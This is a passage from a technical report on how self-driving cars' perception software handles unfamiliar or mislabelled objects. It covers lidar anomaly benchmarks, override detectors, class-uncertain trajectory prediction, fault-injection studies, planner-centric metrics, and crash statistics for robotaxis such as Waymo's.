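Once the software has measured an unnamed object's speed, it can at least predict a straight path, which Uber's software didn't do for objects it labelled "other". Wong and colleagues left motion cues to future work, as did Tian and colleagues, so neither study shows how much those cues would help.

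### Unexpected objects in lidar data

Nekrasov and colleagues built the STU dataset to test lidar software on objects that appear nowhere in its training data. They placed objects such as buckets, chairs, surfboards and a computer monitor on quiet roads and drove towards them with a 128-beam lidar. They staged 68 of the 70 sequences with unexpected objects this way, and the other two came from ordinary driving. The scores cover only objects within 50 metres that returned at least five lidar points. A typical scan has around 100,000 points, of which a few dozen belong to the object.

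The best of the first five methods combined the outputs of three separately trained networks. Its average precision was 5.2 percent, which is poor, though roughly a hundred times better than random guessing because so few points belong to the objects. It found 17 percent of the objects and, judging by its published scores, reported about 12 false objects for each correct one. A method based on the highest raw class score found 26 percent, but with nearly 90 false objects for each correct one.

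The network often gave large unexpected objects a familiar label. In one scan, it confidently classified a chair in the road as a vehicle. The test counts this as a failure, but it is much better for collision avoidance than classifying the chair as road, because the planner still has an obstacle to avoid.

Scores on this dataset have since risen steeply. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested another method on it, and *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an average precision of 74.2 percent on the 19 validation sequences, an improvement of 995 percent, which implies a previous best of about 6.8 percent. The dataset's creators also verified that the 2026 method scores highest on the hidden test sequences.

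The 2025 scores therefore no longer reflect what lidar software can do. It is less certain how much the method improves detection of objects that weren't staged or are more than 50 metres away. On SemanticKITTI, an older lidar dataset, it raised average precision modestly. The paper's explanation, that SemanticKITTI wasn't designed for this kind of test, is plausible, but the method may also suit some kinds of object better than others.

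*Open-Set LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation Guided by Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (2025) introduced another test, based on *nuScenes*, and *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) added three more based on existing driving datasets. The second paper's examples also illustrate the false-alarm problem, with a combination of several networks giving high anomaly scores to many points on ordinary roads and buildings.

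### Sorting objects by harm

Taha and colleagues trained a detector to label objects only as harmful or harmless. They trained and tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator. The test had 6,351 frames and included 11 kinds of object absent from training, such as barrels, hay bales and shopping bags. Average precision was 65 percent for harmful unfamiliar objects and 34 percent for harmless ones. Most of the false detections were pieces of background that the detector labelled harmless. When the researchers ignored detections that matched no labelled object, both figures rose above 71 percent.

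This is reasonable evidence that a detector can find unfamiliar props without having names for them. The props may not have been very unfamiliar, though, because the training data contained more than 120,000 labels for other static objects. Real lidar data are also noisier than a simulator's.

Taha and colleagues mostly define harm as danger to the self-driving vehicle, although they mention its surroundings once. This definition fits pedestrians poorly, because a car can kill a child who poses almost no danger to it. In the version they tested, this doesn't matter inside the danger zone ahead of the car, because the label depends only on position, so a child there counts as harmful just as a concrete block would.

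But the zone does not account for an object's movement, and about 95 percent of the pedestrian labels in the training data were "harmless". If the zone had been one lane wide at Tempe, Herzberg would have entered it around 1.5 seconds before impact, and Uber's system needed 2.1 seconds to stop. Even a perfect detector trained on these labels would have flagged her too late for the car to stop.

The detector's most common error was to label an object harmful one or two saved frames (0.3 to 0.6 seconds) too early. When a pedestrian is about to step into the lane, this early detection is better than the reference label. Taha and colleagues plan a more sophisticated measure of harm. If they added an object's weight or hardness only to reflect danger to the car, a pedestrian would rank below a utility pole, so the measure also needs to include the harm the car would do to others.

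### A simple detector that can override a learned one

Perception Simplex leaves the learned software in control of the car and adds a simple obstacle detector whose limits engineers can work out in advance. Bansal and colleagues used Baidu's Apollo 5.0 as the main driving software and Depth Clustering as the simple detector. When Depth Clustering reports an obstacle, an override checks whether Apollo has reported something in the same place. If Apollo has not, the override calculates whether the car and the obstacle could collide within the time the car needs to stop, and brakes if they could.

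Bansal and colleagues argue that the simple detector needs no classes because, to avoid a collision, a car has to stay out of all the space obstacles fill, and that space is the same however one divides it into objects or names them. They accept that classes are useful for predicting movement and planning manoeuvres.

The design comes with a guarantee. The car will not hit a stationary obstacle above a chosen height that the main software has missed, as long as its speed stays below

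v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is the car's braking deceleration, L is the computing delay, and D is the distance at which the simple detector is certain to find an obstacle of a given height, minus a safety margin. In the simulation, a was 7.5 m/s², L was 0.01 seconds, and the obstacle height was 0.75 metres, to represent the back of a saloon car. The resulting speed limit was 17.7 m/s, or about 40 mph.

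Solving the formula for D gives about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres. Its 32 beams were too far apart to guarantee detection at longer distances. The 64-beam lidar in Waymo's dataset can detect anything taller than half a metre throughout its 75-metre range, which would allow a speed of about 75 mph by the same formula.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

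- Every beam that hits a solid surface has to return a signal, which may not happen in fog, smoke or rain, or with very absorbent, reflective or transparent surfaces.
- The lowest beam has to hit the road before it reaches the obstacle.
- The obstacle has to be wide enough for the beams to hit it. For Waymo's lidar, that means about 17 cm at 75 metres.

Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb that lidar range falls to a tenth in haze and a hundredth in dense fog. That would lower the simulated car's speed limit from 40 mph to about 27 mph in haze and 8 mph in dense fog.

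The formula also assumes that the brakes reach full strength at once, whereas Uber's software took 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground, so the later noise filtering could still remove a real obstacle.

Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's dataset. Of the labelled objects, 7,565 posed a risk of collision and were far enough away to meet the second assumption. An automatic check counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had found them all. In 153 cases the labelled box was too large or misplaced, and in 10 the detector had split a vehicle in two. If all 7,565 were independent, finding no misses would rule out a miss rate above about 0.04 percent, but many are the same object in successive frames. The result also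 depends on the researchers' own judgement of the 163 cases.

They then ran 2,400 simulations of a car approaching a stationary vehicle. In a third of them, they hid Apollo's detections from the override to imitate a complete failure to detect the vehicle. Below the speed limit, the results matched those of a car that braked from the first moment, so the only collisions were ones that braking couldn't have prevented. Above the limit, the override did worse than immediate braking. These results are good evidence that the logic works as designed, but only for one kind of obstacle.

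Bansal and colleagues include Tempe among the crashes that motivated the design, but the override probably would not have saved Herzberg. Uber's software had detected her from 5.6 seconds before impact, and under the published rules the override does not brake for an obstacle that the main software has reported, whatever its label. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps into the road. The override brakes until the main software detects the deer, then stops braking even if the car goes on to hit it, because hitting the deer may be safer than the alternatives. The design therefore protects against objects that the main software misses, but not against those it misclassifies or judges harmless.

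### Needless stops, unknown movements and sparse points

Critics of class-agnostic detection can object that a car using it would stop for steam, spray, leaves and low debris, all of which can return lidar points. Developers can filter out returns that are weak or brief, or that radar doesn't confirm, but the car would then miss some real obstacles. Alternatively, the car could treat every occupied space as an obstacle unless a classifier recognizes something harmless there, such as a plastic bag. A missing label could then no longer cause a crash, though the classifier could still cause one by labeling a real obstacle as harmless.

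There is little evidence on how often such a detector would cause needless braking. In one simulation, Bansal and colleagues put the obstacle in the next lane, and the override caused some extra braking but hardly changed the car's progress. The car started that run at 1 metre per second, so the result is almost no help in predicting needless braking at 45 mph.

A second objection is that the software has no motion model for an unnamed object, so the car has to allow for many possible movements. Suppose the software assumes that a pedestrian can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and an unnamed object at up to 5 m/s². Starting from rest, the pedestrian could move up to 4 metres in two seconds and the unnamed object up to 10. A car that allowed for 10 metres of movement by every unnamed object would drive very slowly on an ordinary street.

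The 16 scenes in the Waymo test contain about 3,200 frames, so on average more than two objects per frame posed a risk of collision under the physical model that Bansal and colleagues used. A car that braked for all of them would hardly move. Bansal and colleagues therefore propose braking only for those that the main software has missed. Measuring an object's speed over several scans also narrows the range of likely movements, though a stationary object can always start to move.

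The third objection concerns small and dark objects. If the beams of Waymo's lidar were evenly spaced, a bucket 30 cm high and wide would return about three points at 50 metres, too few to count in the STU test. At 25 metres it would return about 11, but a car braking at 7.5 m/s² needs 27 metres to stop from 45 mph. Denser lidars help, and so does combining several scans, which the first STU tests didn't do. Neither helps with a surface so dark that it returns no signal. The car needs a camera or radar to detect such a surface, and Bansal and colleagues have not yet extended their guarantee to either.

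## What a wrong label does to prediction and braking

Classifiers usually compute a probability for every class, but most path-prediction software receives only the most probable class. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) presents HAICU, a model that receives all the probabilities.

### Passing on every probability

HAICU receives each object's position, speed, acceleration and class probabilities ten times a second. It combines up to two seconds of these readings with those of nearby road users and outputs a range of possible paths, each with a probability. A change of label alters only some of the input numbers, and HAICU keeps the object's past positions, which Uber's software in Tempe discarded when the label changed.

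Many prediction models assume that a vehicle can't move sideways, but HAICU uses the same simple motion model for every object, which allows movement in any direction.

To show how much the label matters, Ivanovic and colleagues took a scene with several cars and a pedestrian and input every object to HAICU as a pedestrian with complete certainty. HAICU then predicted that the cars would move at walking speed.

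They first tested HAICU on 1,118 hours of driving recorded by Lyft in Palo Alto, at the time the only public dataset with class probabilities. About 2 percent of the objects had their label change at least once. Most of these changes were to or from "unknown", but some 14,500 objects had their label switch between two known classes. One pedestrian, waiting to cross less than 10 metres from the recording car, was relabelled as a "car". The researchers tried replacing each label with the most common one over half a second, but this corrected only 1 to 3 percent of the switches, evidently because most wrong labels lasted too long for such a short filter to remove.

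The Lyft data was a poor test because the classifier was overconfident. It gave the top class a probability of more than 90 percent on average, even though labels sometimes switched. The researchers therefore published a second dataset, PUP, with 1,637 ten-second scenes from Tokyo and the classifier's unfiltered probabilities. The table gives the average distance between predicted and actual positions over three seconds in PUP.

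| Road users | HAICU with all probabilities | HAICU with top class only | Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.65 m | 0.69 m | 0.75 m |
| Bicycles | 0.54 m | 0.56 m | 0.61 m |
| Pedestrians | 0.62 m | 0.58 m | 0.50 m |

HAICU builds on an older model, Trajectron++, which needs one fixed class per object. The researchers gave it the class that each object had most often during the recording. A car on the road wouldn't have the full recording to work from, and this advantage may explain part of Trajectron++'s lead on pedestrians.

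But HAICU also predicted pedestrians slightly better with the top class alone than with all the probabilities. That 4 cm difference may be chance, since pedestrians made up only 4 percent of the objects and the paper gives no separate margin of error for them. The 12 cm gap to Trajectron++ is less likely to be chance, so HAICU's average gain doesn't show that it predicts pedestrians better.

### When the less likely class is the dangerous one

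The distances in the table cover only each model's most likely path. For braking, a less likely path can matter more. In an example with invented figures, an object is in the lane beside the car's, and the software computes a 60 percent probability that it is a bicycle and 40 percent that it is a pedestrian.

| Class | Probability | Predicted path | Chance of a collision if the car keeps its speed |
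|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 60% | Along the next lane | 0.5% |
| Pedestrian | 40% | Across the car's lane | 50% |

If the software keeps only the top class, it computes a collision risk of 0.5 percent. If it keeps both, the risk is

0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 50% = 20.3%

If the car brakes for any risk above about 1 percent, it drives on with the top class alone and brakes with both classes.

Keeping both classes also makes the car's behaviour steadier. If the probabilities shift to 45 percent bicycle and 55 percent pedestrian, the risk based on the top class alone jumps from 0.5 to 50 percent, while the risk based on both rises only from 20.3 to 27.7 percent.

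But the software has to keep the two paths separate. If it averaged them, it would predict a diagonal path that neither a cyclist nor a pedestrian is likely to take. It also needs calibrated probabilities, because an overconfident classifier can give the pedestrian class almost no weight.

### Uncertain positions and end-to-end systems

Prediction software can be overconfident about an object's position and speed as well as its class. In *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting*, Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021) gave a prediction model the tracker's estimate of its own uncertainty. This alone wasn't enough, because standard training rewards a model for concentrating its predictions tightly around the true position, so they also penalized the model when the spread of its predictions didn't match the tracker's uncertainty.

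On vehicles in *nuScenes*, using a real lidar detector and tracker, the new model's average error three seconds ahead was 3.09 metres, compared with 3.66 metres for Trajectron++. The difference in overconfidence was larger. A zone that should have contained the vehicle's true position 86 percent of the time contained it about 15 percent of the time with Trajectron++ and 55 percent with the new model. A planner relying on either model would often treat occupied road as free.

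In the same tests, Trajectron++ had a prediction error of 2.34 metres with hand-labelled positions instead of a real detector's, so imperfect detection and tracking seem to have added more than a metre.

End-to-end systems can pass a network's internal features to the prediction stage instead of a label, so they don't have to commit to one class. Ivanovic and colleagues object in the HAICU paper that such systems handle class uncertainty only implicitly. HAICU lets an engineer change "bicycle" to "pedestrian" and check how the prediction responds, which is hard to do in an end-to-end system.

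The researchers also discuss MultiXNet, an end-to-end system that makes a separate prediction for each class. This keeps every class under consideration, but the planner has more paths to consider as the number of classes grows, unless it picks one class. When the researchers built a version of HAICU with separate outputs for each class, its average error on PUP was 0.84 metres, compared with 0.65 metres for the original. They believe the outputs competed to predict the same path during training.

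### Inserting errors and counting collisions

Fault injection tests whether an error would make a car crash, which the size of the error in metres doesn't show. Testers insert errors into driving software, usually in a simulator, and record what the car does. An early tool, *AVFI* (2019), altered the neural network that drove a simulated car and counted accidents and traffic violations per kilometre.

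In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues altered the list of objects that the car's controller receives, so it didn't matter which sensor or network might have caused the error. In their simulation, a self-driving car had to cross a one-way street without traffic lights while five cars with right of way approached at up to 54 km/h (34 mph). They ran the simulation 8,695 times without inserted errors and 9,661 times with them.

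| Inserted error | Odds of a collision compared with normal runs |
|---|---|
| A real vehicle is missing | 5.2 times |
| Vehicles vanish within a blind region 40 to 60 degrees wide | 4.9 times |
| Positions are rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.5 times |
| A vehicle appears that doesn't exist | 2.2 times |
| Information arrives 0.3 or 0.6 seconds late | 1.8 times |
| Distances are wrong by up to 100 percent | 1.5 times (not statistically significant) |

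Judging by the published statistics, a little over 1 percent of normal runs ended in a collision. Odds 5.2 times as high mean a collision in roughly 6 percent of runs.

Collisions were more likely when an error lasted than when it flickered. In some runs, the simulator could turn the error on or off every 14.5 milliseconds, and the odds of a collision were 2.3 times normal. In others, it set the error on or off once, at the start, for the whole run, and the odds were 3.9 times normal.

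That second figure understates the danger of a lasting error because it includes runs without one. The chance of inserting an error was between 1 and 50 percent, so more than 80 percent of these runs had none. If those runs crashed as rarely as normal ones, about a fifth of the runs with a lasting error ended in a collision.

A 1 or 5 percent chance of error had no measurable effect on collisions, but a 50 percent chance multiplied the odds of a collision by 8.5. A delay of 0.3 seconds had no clear effect either, but a delay of 0.6 seconds tripled the odds. At full speed, a crossing car travels about 4 metres (roughly one car length) in 0.3 seconds and about 9 metres (roughly two car lengths) in 0.6 seconds.

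The odds also depended on which vehicle the error affected. Hiding or inventing the first or second crossing car raised them five to six times, but doing so with the third cut them to about a quarter of normal. Nascimento and colleagues attribute this to the timing of the traffic in their scenario. An error is dangerous when it makes the car choose a gap that isn't there, and the third car probably had little effect on that choice.

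The study's other measure, how close the car came to the nearest vehicle, is less trustworthy. With inserted errors, the average minimum distance fell from 8.6 to 7.0 metres. But it fell by 1.6 metres even when the chance of an error was only 1 percent, almost as much as at 50 percent. Errors that rare could hardly lower the average that much. Switching on the injection software may have changed something else, such as the controller's timing. The collision figures don't have this problem, because they stayed near normal when errors were rare.

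### Wrong labels are harder to test

Nascimento and colleagues mention that a system could mistake a pedestrian for a cyclist, but they didn't simulate that error, and all the other road users in their simulation were cars. Their results for undetected vehicles still give a rough idea of the danger, because a planner can ignore a mislabelled object much as if the detector had missed it.

*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes 2,400 tests in which researchers inserted faults into the graphics processor running the driving software. A very small share of the faults caused a misclassification, and none of those faults changed the steering, throttle or brake commands. The researchers attribute this to sensor fusion, since one sensor can compensate for a fault in another.

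This is weak evidence about cases like Tempe. Only 2 percent of the misclassifications lasted more than one frame, and later frames corrected them. A random hardware fault gives the software one bad reading among many good ones. But a woman pushing a bicycle can be ambiguous in every frame and on several sensors at once, so combining sensor data or waiting for the next frame may not correct the label.

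Researchers can also leave the perception software unaltered and search for scenes in which it fails, as *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) did with Baidu's Apollo. In one simulated crash, Apollo detected the obstacle only 45 percent of the time over the last four seconds. Detection became reliable about half a second before impact, which was too late. At 30 mph, a car travels less than 7 metres in half a second but needs about 13 metres to stop when braking hard at 7 m/s². In another crash, Apollo never detected a deer at an intersection.

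### Scoring a detector by the car's plan

Average precision, the usual score for detectors, penalizes missing a car far behind as much as missing one directly ahead. A planner-centred metric instead measures how much a detection error changes what the self-driving car would do.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, introduced the best-known one, called PKL. They trained a neural planner on more than 1.2 million vehicle paths from *nuScenes*. It outputs the probability that the car will be at each position over the next four seconds or so. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detector's objects, then compare the two sets of probabilities:

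PKL = sum of P × ln(P ÷ Q)

P is the probability of a position given the true objects, and Q is its probability given the detected objects. If the detector is perfect, PKL is zero.

In a simplified example, the planner can only stop or continue, and it assigns a 90 percent probability to stopping when a pedestrian is ahead. If the detector misses the pedestrian, that probability drops to 10 percent, and PKL is 0.9 × ln(9) + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If the detector instead misses a parked car behind the vehicle, the probability might drop only to 89 percent, for a PKL of about 0.0005. Average precision would count one missed object in each case.

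Philion and colleagues removed vehicles from the detector's output and found that PKL rose more when the missing vehicles were close or fast. The standard *nuScenes* score hardly changed. They then showed people pairs of flawed detections that the two scores ranked differently and asked which was more dangerous. Of the 730 responses, 79 percent matched PKL's ranking. The respondents were online workers without technical training, and some of their comments suggest that they misunderstood the task.

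*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) used PKL to score every detector entered in the *nuScenes* challenge. Across all entries, PKL and average precision gave nearly the same ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean an identical order). Among the competitive entries, the correlation was only 0.47. Average precision can therefore separate good detectors from poor ones, but it is much less reliable for identifying which good detectors would disturb the car's plan least.

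Their results for two detectors, Noah and MEGVII, show one reason. Noah has the higher average precision, 0.65 against 0.53, but average precision covers all confidence thresholds, while a car has to use one. The table gives PKL for cars at different thresholds, and lower is better.

| Confidence threshold for cars | MEGVII | Noah |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.35 | 2.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
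| 0.9 | 2.61 | 3.60 |

Noah is better at the two middle thresholds but worse at 0.1 and 0.9. Detecting a car that isn't there and discarding a real one both change the driving plan.

PKL has a serious gap in that it ignores wrong labels. The planner's input has eight layers. Three show the map, five show the outlines of objects at five moments, and none shows an object's class. If a detector drew a perfect box around a pedestrian but labelled it "bicycle", the planner would receive the same input as it would with the correct label, and PKL would register no error.

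Averages can also hide rare dangers. At night, the Noah detector's average precision fell from 0.65 to 0.39, yet its PKL, where lower is better, improved from 0.65 to 0.25. Guo and colleagues suggest that night scenes are easier to plan for because they contain fewer objects, especially pedestrians. They mostly report the median PKL to limit the influence of extreme values, so a detector could score very well even if it missed a pedestrian in one frame out of a hundred, with disastrous results.

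Other researchers doubt that detection should be scored with a single planner. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) points out that a worse score may be due to the planner, since a better one might cope with the same detection errors. According to *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021), retraining the planner can also change the scores, and a given PKL value is hard to interpret.

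The strongest evidence against relying on planner-centred metrics comes from *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023), which compared detectors' scores with how well a simulated car drove using each detector. A planner-centred measure had a correlation of 0.77 with the number of collisions, but measures based on average precision correlated considerably more strongly. The planner-centred measure was the distance between planned paths, not PKL, and a different planner might change the result. Still, a developer has good reason to check both kinds of score.

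### From the simulator to the road

Whether a simulated car crashes depends on how realistic its simulated detection errors are. To save computing time, researchers often replace the detector with a simple statistical model of its errors. In *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021), such models appeared to match the detector's errors about equally well, but the planner behaved differently with each.

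A detector's misses may be more dangerous when they come in a row. Suppose a detector that runs at ten frames a second misses a pedestrian in 10 percent of frames. If the misses are evenly spread, each gap lasts a tenth of a second. If ten of them come in a row, the car travels 13 metres at 30 mph without detecting the pedestrian. The miss rate is the same in both cases, but only the long gap is likely to cause a crash.

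*ICSFuzz* (2024) reports that the collision detector in the CARLA simulator misses some collisions, so a study that relies on it may report too few.

Most of this work uses open-source or simplified driving software, because companies don't release their own. Nascimento and colleagues used a controller that finds a gap in traffic and adjusts the car's speed to reach it. A commercial robotaxi has more ways to recover from a late detection, such as a separate emergency braking system, so the same error might cause fewer crashes.

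The choice of scenario can determine which errors appear dangerous. In the intersection study, rotating the positions of other vehicles by 25 degrees to the right raised the odds of a collision about sevenfold, while rotating them to the left had no measurable effect. All the traffic came from the left, so the result would presumably reverse if traffic came from the right. Converting a fivefold rise in the odds of a collision into a crash rate would require knowing how often real detectors lose a crossing vehicle, and for how long.

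## How often it happens on the road, and what safety standards ask for

Simulation can show how much a missing or mislabelled vehicle raises the odds of a crash, but not how often cars on public roads make such errors. Nobody outside the companies knows that figure. The closest public records are California's disengagement reports, NHTSA's crash reports and the safety figures that companies choose to publish. None has a field for how the software classified an object.

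### Disengagement reports

A disengagement happens when a car under test leaves autonomous mode, either because the software hands over control or because the test driver takes it. For years, California made companies with a testing permit file an annual list of disengagements that involved a technical failure or a safety concern. Each entry gave the date, the type of road, who ended autonomous mode and a short description of the cause in the company's own words. Waymo, for instance, often blamed a perception component that had failed to detect an object correctly. That could mean the software had missed the object, misclassified it or put it in the wrong place.

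*Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* by Banerjee and co-authors (2018) is the best-known attempt to sort these descriptions. It covers reports on 144 cars that drove about 1.1 million miles between 2014 and 2017, with 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents, and uses text-analysis software to group the stated causes. It attributes 64 percent of the disengagements to the machine-learning systems for perception and for decisions and control. Misclassification can account for only part of that share, and the cars' software is now about a decade old.

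Test drivers also can't respond to errors they don't notice. If Herzberg had stopped at the edge of the car's lane in Tempe, the trip would probably have produced no disengagement, even though the software repeatedly relabelled her. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel has no test driver to take over, so disengagement reports cover less of a company's driving as it removes its drivers.

### Crash reports

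Early crash reports mostly described mistakes by other drivers. *Autonomous Vehicles*, a study from 2016, covers twelve accidents and puts the self-driving car at fault in one, in which it wrongly predicted that another vehicle, which it had presumably recognized, would give way. Favarò and colleagues (2017), in *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, found that the most common crash was a conventional car running into the back of a self-driving one. They calculated that self-driving cars had an accident every 42,000 miles, compared with about every 500,000 for conventional cars. But California required companies to report any property damage, while human drivers don't report most scrapes.

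Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies nationwide to report crashes in which the automation was engaged within 30 seconds of impact. Each report has coded fields, such as speed, injuries, airbags and what the vehicle was doing beforehand, plus the company's own narrative. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the reporting threshold for property damage, which should remove many trivial incidents.

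*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes how these data have to be prepared before use. The three IIHS researchers reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents and excluded those that happened off public roads, weren't crashes or occurred while a human was driving. They then read the remaining 736 narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22 percent.

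They judged the self-driving vehicle to be the likely main contributor in 23, or 14 percent, of those 159 more serious crashes. Recognition errors could account for up to roughly that share, since a car that hits something it failed to recognize will usually be the main contributor. The true share could be higher, because a car can also fail to avoid a crash that someone else started, as Cruise's did in San Francisco.

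The narratives are a poor source for anything more specific. Companies redact parts of nearly all of them. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to extract facts from the narratives and compared the results with the coded fields. The fields recorded an airbag deployment in 112 crashes, but at least 20 of the narratives for those crashes omitted it. In 26 crashes, the point of contact indicated that the self-driving vehicle had hit the other party, but the model reached that conclusion from the narrative in only 7. Jang attributes this to the model picking up the operator's framing of the event. Since a narrative can omit even an airbag deployment, the lack of any mention of a misclassification is little evidence that none occurred.

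Crash categories can obscure collisions with the people most relevant to this report. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) has a crash type for pedestrians but counts collisions with bicyclists and scooters as "Multiple Vehicle Collision". A person pushing a bicycle could plausibly be counted in either group.

Still, the federal data contain indirect evidence. Jang used data from 2021–2024 to compare the mix of crash types between driverless vehicles and human drivers. The share of single-vehicle crashes, which include hitting poles and other fixed objects, was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, depending on which crashes counted as serious enough to compare. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the self-driving vehicle hit the one in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit it from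 behind. Robotaxis therefore seem to have little of the trouble with vehicles ahead that led to three deaths in the BlueCruise crashes. But these are shares of crashes, not rates per mile, and nearly all the vehicles were Waymo's or Cruise's.

If a robotaxi brakes for a hazard that isn't there and the car behind hits it, the crash report describes a human driver running into a robotaxi. Teoh and colleagues found that in two-vehicle crashes, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 percent less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 65 percent less to 3 percent more. Phantom braking is therefore unlikely to cause many crashes for Waymo, though it may still annoy passengers.

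### Waymo's record with pedestrians and cyclists

Calculating a crash rate requires mileage as well as the number of crashes, and no federal rule makes companies report mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their crashes with an estimate of the crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

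| Crashes with an injury, to June 2026 | Pedestrian | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 7 | 9 |
| Expected from human drivers | 93 | 65 |
| Waymo, per million miles | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Human drivers, per million miles | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Reduction | 93% | 86% |
| Approximate 95% interval | 84–97% | 74–94% |

The rates and intervals in the table are calculated from Waymo's counts. The intervals are too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in the human estimate.

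*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, reached similar results with fewer miles. It analysed 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025 and found statistically significant reductions in crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists, which Waymo gives as 92 and 82 percent. This was also a Waymo study, but the company publishes its crash list and mileage so that others can repeat the calculation.

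In the main independent check, Teoh and colleagues examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. They found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (95 percent interval, 60 to 75 percent).

Their results for people outside cars are much less certain. Waymo had one police-reportable crash with a pedestrian, which is 0.24 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.03 to 1.69. It had three with cyclists, which is 1.19 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. The cyclist result is compatible with Waymo being either much safer or much more dangerous for cyclists than human drivers.

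Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is nearly five times the rate that Teoh and colleagues used for crashes with cyclists, and about four times the rate they used for pedestrians. Part of the difference comes from unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that the police never learn of 32 percent of injury crashes, so it divides the reported number by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, including dense centres where more people walk and cycle, while Teoh and colleagues combined crashes and mileage from whole urban areas.

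The choice of benchmark matters most for cyclists, for whom the size of the benefit is still uncertain. At the human rates in the IIHS study, drivers would have about 23 crashes with pedestrians and 14 with cyclists over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's 7 pedestrian crashes would still be a clear reduction, of about 69 percent. Its 9 cyclist crashes would be a reduction of only 34 percent, which could easily be chance. This rough calculation probably understates both reductions, because the IIHS rates include quiet suburbs and omit unreported crashes.

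Critics also question what the comparison measures. Teoh and colleagues point out that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it doesn't make a system "safe". Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. In the IIHS sample, nearly half of the Waymo cars in driverless crashes had no one inside to be injured, which lowers the injury rate. Jang estimates that empty vehicles explain about 42 percent of the apparent gap in injuries between driverless and human crashes. This objection barely applies to injuries among pedestrians and cyclists, who are outside the car whether or not it is occupied.

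### Why a good record can coexist with a weakness

A wrong label leads to an injury only if someone is in the car's way, the error lasts, and nothing else prevents the collision in time. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose a robotaxi has to slow or stop for a pedestrian once every ten miles, or about 27 million times in 271.3 million miles. If the software seriously mislabelled the pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters, it would make about 2,700 such errors. If one in 400 of those errors led to an injury, there would be about 7 injuries, the number Waymo reported. But a system that never mislabelled anyone could also have 7 unavoidable injury crashes, so their injury counts wouldn't show which system mislabels people.

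Robotaxis also avoid common human failures such as drunk driving and phone use at the wheel. A system could therefore make mistakes that hardly any attentive driver would make and still injure far fewer people overall than human drivers do.

A weakness that affects a small group is even harder to find. Suppose people pushing bicycles, bins or prams make up 1 percent of pedestrians injured by human drivers. About one of the 93 expected crashes would then involve such a person. If robotaxis were three times as dangerous to this group as human drivers are, about 3 of their 7 crashes would involve someone in the group, and the overall reduction would still be 93 percent. To detect the problem, researchers would need data on many more crashes, including what each injured person was doing.

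Near misses would provide more data, but companies don't have to report them. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that collected hundreds of complaints and records about Waymo's cars. San Francisco residents described close calls with pedestrians, cyclists, schoolchildren and wheelchair users. Waymo replied that such incidents occur in a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. Complaints can't show how often near misses happen, and a frightened pedestrian can't tell whether the car misclassified her or correctly predicted that it would pass without touching her. Arizona legislators proposed a bill requiring companies to report near misses to regulators, but it failed.

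### The argument from rarity

A clean record over a limited distance says little about very rare events. If an event happens at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3, so after n miles without an event, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is

r = 3 ÷ n

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. The upper bound on the fatal crash rate is then 3 ÷ 50 million, or 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in their data were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about one per 50 million. Waymo's record was therefore compatible with a fatal crash rate nearly three times the human one. Waymo would have needed about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to bring the upper bound down to the human rate.

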